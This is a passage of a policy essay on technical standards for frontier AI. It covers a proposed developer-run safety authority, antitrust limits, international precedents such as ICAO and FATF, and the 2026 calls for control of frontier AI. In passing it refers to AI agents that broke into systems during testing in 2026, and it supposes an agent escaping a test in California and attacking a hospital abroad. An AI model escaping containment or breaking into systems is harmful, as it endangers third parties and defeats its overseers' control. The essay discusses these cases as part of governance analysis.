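Amodei, one of SAFA's planned founders, has said that voluntary rules are insufficient. On 30 November, he proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits and let the government block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, because large developers could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Tam's *United States* reports that Congress had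 passed none of the bills for compulsory audits or incident reports by late November.

### The antitrust question

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept a common technical standard, since it can help buyers compare products. They are much more hostile to an agreement to produce less. A shared form for incident reports would carry little antitrust risk for SAFA, but a promise by all three founders to delay their next models for three months could look like a plan to limit supply.

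A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

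Excluding a rival can also break the law. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in the National Electrical Code. They won the vote by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the campaign did not qualify for the exemption from antitrust law that protects lobbying. If SAFA's founders chose a test mainly because open models would fail it, they could face a similar claim.

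Federal oversight would have helped protect the authority from antitrust claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that members of the New York Stock Exchange could agree on fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those commissions. The draft executive order could not have provided the same protection by itself, since only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust law.

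In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", meaning companies protecting themselves from competitors.

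Ferguson's suspicion is a good argument against a broad waiver, but most of SAFA's reported functions may not need one. The founders would need a waiver mainly for a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis proposed but which is not among SAFA's reported functions. Congress could allow developers to jointly pause a particular kind of training after a serious incident, for a fixed time and under a public official's supervision. It could also exclude agreements on prices and customers from the waiver, and require SAFA to admit any qualified developer on equal terms.

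### How outsiders could judge SAFA

If SAFA announced after a year that it had reviewed 20 models and passed them all, outsiders could not tell whether the models were safe or the tests were easy. They would learn more from the following:

- A public record of when SAFA received each model, what it tested, what it found and when the developer released the model. SLCG could identify the 13 brokerages only because information about complaints against brokers is public.
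- Signed agreements that guarantee access for several years, including to models the developer uses only internally.
- The names, employers and funders of the people who set the limits, with rules on when they may go to work for a developer.
- Published conditions for joining, and an appeal to someone whom the founders do not pay.
- A list of penalties that members have accepted in advance, large enough to outweigh the gain from an early release.

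Even with these documents, SAFA's authority would be untested, because nobody would yet have defied it. Better evidence would be SAFA ruling against a profitable model from one of its founders, and the founder then withholding the model. SAFA would have to publish its ruling before the company announced its decision, because developers sometimes withhold models for their own reasons, as OpenAI did in September 2026 without any standards authority.

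## Could technical standards support an international agreement on advanced AI?

Even a strict authority run by American developers could not bind developers in China. Binding them would take an agreement between governments. Technical standards could provide the common definitions, tests and reporting forms for such an agreement, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, let inspectors in and punish violations. In autumn 2026, two groups of governments called for common standards on frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China signed either call.

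### Cihon's case for standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes the most detailed early argument, which begins with competition between countries. A government that wants to attract AI companies may relax its rules, and others may follow to avoid losing business. National rules alone may therefore fail to contain the risks, which Cihon says range from biased systems to threats to human survival.

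Cihon turns to standards because the bodies that write them already exist and can reach most of the world. Their cybersecurity practices, for example, have spread to nearly 160 countries. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Rival laboratories and states want to know that the others are being careful, but complete openness could be dangerous if it revealed how to build a powerful system.
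2. A public commitment to a standard gives partial information. Rivals learn which safety procedures a laboratory follows without seeing its models.
3. Standards committees give opponents a regular place to reconcile their views.
4. Once the committees agree, the standard carries safe practices to laboratories that had not developed their own, and regular use can make caution part of their culture.
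5. A first agreement on definitions or measurements makes a stricter agreement easier later.
6. Governments and customers can then enforce the standard through treaties, national laws and purchasing.

For the fifth step, Cihon cites nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The ozone example is less helpful than it looks because the Vienna Convention was already a treaty, not a technical standard, and the Montreal Protocol worked partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

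Cihon also acknowledges that market forces will not spread standards for fundamental research or for other practices far removed from a sale. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable chatbot, but they never see the experiments that did not lead to a product.

This limit also weakens Cihon's answer to the objection that standards could speed up a race between laboratories by making development more efficient. Cihon replies that safety standards and greater trust could counteract this. But companies will adopt standards that improve efficiency for their own benefit, while somebody has to organise and enforce the safety standards for research, so the acceleration could easily come first.

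### How the argument has held up

The limit Cihon identified has held up best. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened mostly during training and testing, with no sale involved, and government agencies wrote the main practices against them. Cihon also noted in 2019 that leading laboratories were absent from the standards committees. Roberts and Ziosi heard the same in 2025, although some developers have since begun to take part. The Partnership on AI now has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committee, as Cihon recommended.

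The prediction that standards would spread good practice is partly right. At least one frontier developer has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but OpenAI apparently has not.

The claim about trust between states has the least support. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has not visibly reassured any foreign government about its models, and no government has publicly cited a rival's certificates as a reason to restrain its own developers. But this is hardly a fair test, because the standard reveals so little about dangerous capabilities. A standard that required comparable tests of models' hacking abilities might build more trust.

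### Which countries should write which standards

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that standards bodies had mostly worked on general terminology and had only recently moved to management processes. Little of their work was specific to frontier AI. Fort proposed that national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, should help fill this gap because they have technical experts and government backing and already work with one another.

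Fort compares three groups of countries on how quickly they could respond to progress in AI, how widely others would accept their standards, and how much expertise they have:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and the ten countries that first signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024, including the US, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Management processes and tests, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
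| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| A wide membership like that of the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Connection standards, and shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

The three groups could work at the same time, with the institutes keeping their standards consistent. Incident response is a sensible subject for the United States and China, because neither would have to reveal how capable its best model is. If an agent that escaped from a test in California broke into a hospital in Shanghai, the developer would need to know whom to call and what to tell them. Even allies can lack such an arrangement, as Australia discovered when OpenAI reported a break-in to a general inbox.

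Fort's first group has proved less united than Fort assumed. Fort considered it suitable for safety thresholds because its members had similar values and appetites for risk. But only five of the 11 were among the first signatories of the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, and only two, Canada and France, signed the November call when it appeared.

### Food, aviation and money laundering

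Other fields have turned voluntary or loosely binding standards into something governments take seriously, each in a different way.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes food standards that no country has to adopt. The standards gained legal weight in 1995, when a WTO agreement on food safety named Codex as its benchmark. A country that follows Codex is now presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country with a stricter rule may have to justify it with a scientific risk assessment. The European Union lost a case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones because it had no adequate risk assessment. The United States and Canada then put tariffs on European goods, but the EU kept the ban.

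Legal force also made the committee's decisions more contentious. Codex approved its standards on several of these hormones in 1995 by only 33 votes to 29. In 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 to 67. Governments that might have ignored a voluntary text had a reason to fight over one that could make them lose a trade dispute. A limit on the capabilities of AI models would probably be at least as divisive.

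Aviation standards rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A country that does not apply an ICAO standard must report the difference. Other countries only have to recognise its pilots' licences and aircraft certificates if its requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum. Since 1999, ICAO has also audited how well governments supervise their airlines.

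ICAO's findings can lead governments to act, even though ICAO cannot ground an aircraft itself. After an ICAO audit of Thailand found serious problems in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and later that year the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reformed its regulator and reinspected its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Governments examine one another's compliance, and FATF publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then check customers from those countries more carefully or stop dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being placed on the "grey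 list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Some governments responded to FATF by passing laws that they barely enforced, so since 2013 its examiners have also assessed whether the laws work. An international standard for AI could run into the same problem if assessors only checked that developers had a safety framework.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

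| System | What gives its standards force | How far AI has the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A trade agreement that refers to its standards, and tariffs on countries that lose a case | Partly: trade law covers standards for goods, but most people use frontier models as an online service |
| ICAO | A treaty, audits of governments, and countries that can refuse foreign airlines | Barely: there is no treaty, and few countries have a frontier AI regulator to audit |
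| FATF | Mutual examinations, public lists, and banks that avoid listed countries | Potentially: a few companies supply most of the advanced chips that developers need |

Governments do have one of the same reasons to cooperate on AI as on aviation. Every government wants foreign aircraft over its cities to be safe, and the break-in in Australia gave governments a similar interest in how foreign developers test their agents. But a foreign airline needs a country's permission to land, which the country can refuse, and there is no equivalent way to keep out an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad and attacks it.

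FATF is the most promising model because access to chips could be used to enforce safety standards, much as access to banks is used to enforce FATF's standards. The governments that control the supply of advanced chips could restrict them to data centres whose users pass safety audits. They already restrict chips for other reasons. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026).

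But the leading developers are mostly American, so the United States would have to use this power against its own companies. It would also have to persuade China that the aim was safety, not commercial or military advantage. A developer in a small country might comply to get chips, but China could respond by making more of its own chips.

### What a standard could supply

Nuclear testing shows how much a treaty can depend on measurement. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from shock waves in the earth. The Americans had developed their formulas largely from tests in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more energy than at the main Soviet site, so they tended to overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. The US government publicly charged that the Soviet Union had probably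 broken the limit.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force two years later with much stronger verification rules. Better relations at the end of the Cold War helped too, but the joint measurements gave both governments a firmer basis for judging compliance.

An agreement on AI would need common methods for at least four things:

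- Definitions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 computing operations falls between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. If two governments promised to tell each other about every frontier model, they could disagree about whether this one counted.
- Tests. Suppose the agreement covers any model that completes more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. One country's institute gives the model an hour for each task and reports 15 successes. Another gives it ten hours and reports 30. A standard could fix the time, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
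- Incident reports. Every developer could use the same form to record when it noticed the problem, which systems its agents had reached, whether it had stopped them, and whom to contact.
- Audits. A standard could specify which records inspectors examine, how the developer protects them from tampering, and how much evidence supports a finding.

A government may refuse to show a rival its hacking tests, because they could reveal weaknesses it knows about. Two institutes could instead keep their tasks private and compare results on an older model that anyone can download. If one reported a score of 30 and the other 45, they would know that their tests differed in difficulty before arguing about a secret model. This would be a modest version of the 1988 experiment, and neither country would have to open a laboratory to the other.

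### What governments would have to settle

Two governments could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to allow the model. A country whose developers are behind might want a limit of 20 tasks, which would stop the leader's next release, while the leader might insist on 40. Experts can estimate the damage each limit would permit, but they cannot decide for the people at risk how much is acceptable.

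A standard also does not give anyone the right to enter a data centre. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements allowing it. An AI agreement would need similar consent. Inspections would still be difficult, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a copy of a model's weights may fit on a few hard drives.

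The last gap is penalties, which in all three precedents came from outside the organisation that wrote the standards, in the form of tariffs, lost air routes or banks' reluctance to do business. Governments could punish a violation of an AI agreement by withholding chips or banning the developer's products. They would have to choose the penalty in advance, because a government whose own company had broken the rules would have an incentive to argue for a mild one.

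### Joint work by ISO, IEC and ITU

ISO, IEC and ITU have coordinated their work for decades and now do so on AI. In 2025, they launched a shared database of AI standards, which should help officials in countries with few specialists find the standards that exist. In a joint statement at the AI standards summit they held in Seoul that December, they promised to pay more attention to social effects and human rights, involve more kinds of people, and help countries build the skills to take part.

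These are useful aims, but none of them specifies a test or a limit for frontier models. Fort adds that the price of ISO and IEC standards makes their benefits harder to share. Critics of ITU say its procedures are not rigorous enough to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and Fort reports that several important participants, including some major US companies, have dropped out. Fort therefore considers ISO and IEC the more promising place for AI standards.

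Standards bodies' greatest advantage for an international agreement is that American and Chinese experts already work together in them. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Since neither country can veto a text, the committee could develop a form for reporting incidents or a vocabulary for frontier AI while the two governments were still arguing about limits on AI.

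### China's standards and risk frameworks

The Chinese government supports international standards in principle. In its global action plan on AI governance, published in July 2025, it called for faster work on AI standards through ISO, IEC and ITU. Some Chinese standards are compulsory, including one on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. China therefore has experience of turning detailed technical documents into law, and in AI it may have more than the United States.

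Chinese institutions have also written about the dangers that concern Western developers. China's cybersecurity standards committee updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and included the risk that people lose control of AI. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a frontier risk framework that builds on general risk-management standards such as ISO 31000.

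The Shanghai framework sets two kinds of threshold for dangers that include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. American and Chinese experts therefore already have similar concepts they can use to draft common definitions.

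However, the framework does not bind other Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. It may also set its red lines at a different level of danger from an American developer's framework, even if both use the term "unacceptable risk".

Countries have more technical common ground than political trust. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains. The signatories aim to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", though the declaration does not name China. Tseng reports that a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry responded that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". One of the pact's proposed working groups will deal with AI security and resilience. It could produce useful common practices, but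 China would not be part of it.

### The September call

The declaration of September 2026 was open to every country. Finland and Norway launched it on the 21st with 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, but the published list has 20.) The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

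- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access;
- governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get expertise;
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

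The third request goes well beyond a technical standard, because verification would need access and somebody would have to choose the thresholds. The first request confuses the roles of companies and governments. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing compulsory, and the call does not ask governments to pass such a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is also not binding and specifies no thresholds or testing system.

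The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. The call was open to any country, so China's objection to exclusive groupings cannot explain its absence. The American position was clearer, as Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

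The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start more narrowly, by agreeing on things they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. They would also develop ways to verify each other's promises, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). A ban on designing biological weapons would avoid much of the argument over acceptable risk, since few governments would openly defend the practice. But the tests would still have to show whether a model could help someone design such weapons.

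### The Paris call

France organised a second declaration, the Paris call of 9 November, which built on talks at the G7 summit in June. It has fewer countries than the first but includes companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society organisations.

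The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, BetaKit reports. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers are to create a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the international network that grew out of the AI safety institutes. The framework will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories will publish results in standard formats in a public repository, unless the results are sensitive, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have a way of shutting them down.

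A common format would let a government compare OpenAI's results with Mistral's, which is close to the kind of help that standards can give a future agreement. The exception for sensitive results could remove much of the benefit, though, because developers have the most reason to withhold findings on hacking and biological weapons.

The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Because their home government has made no promise, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are bound only by their own. France and Canada could make the Paris standards a condition of sale within their borders, but the call does not oblige them to. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University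 of Ottawa, did not object to the call's content but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

Britain and Japan took part in the Paris meeting but were not listed as signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on how to assess risk but stressed that countries could supervise models differently. Standards can allow for this, because two countries can use the same hacking test and set different limits. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Unlike the first signatories of either call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. A common form for reporting incidents would be a realistic first request, since it would not require either government to slow its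 developers down.
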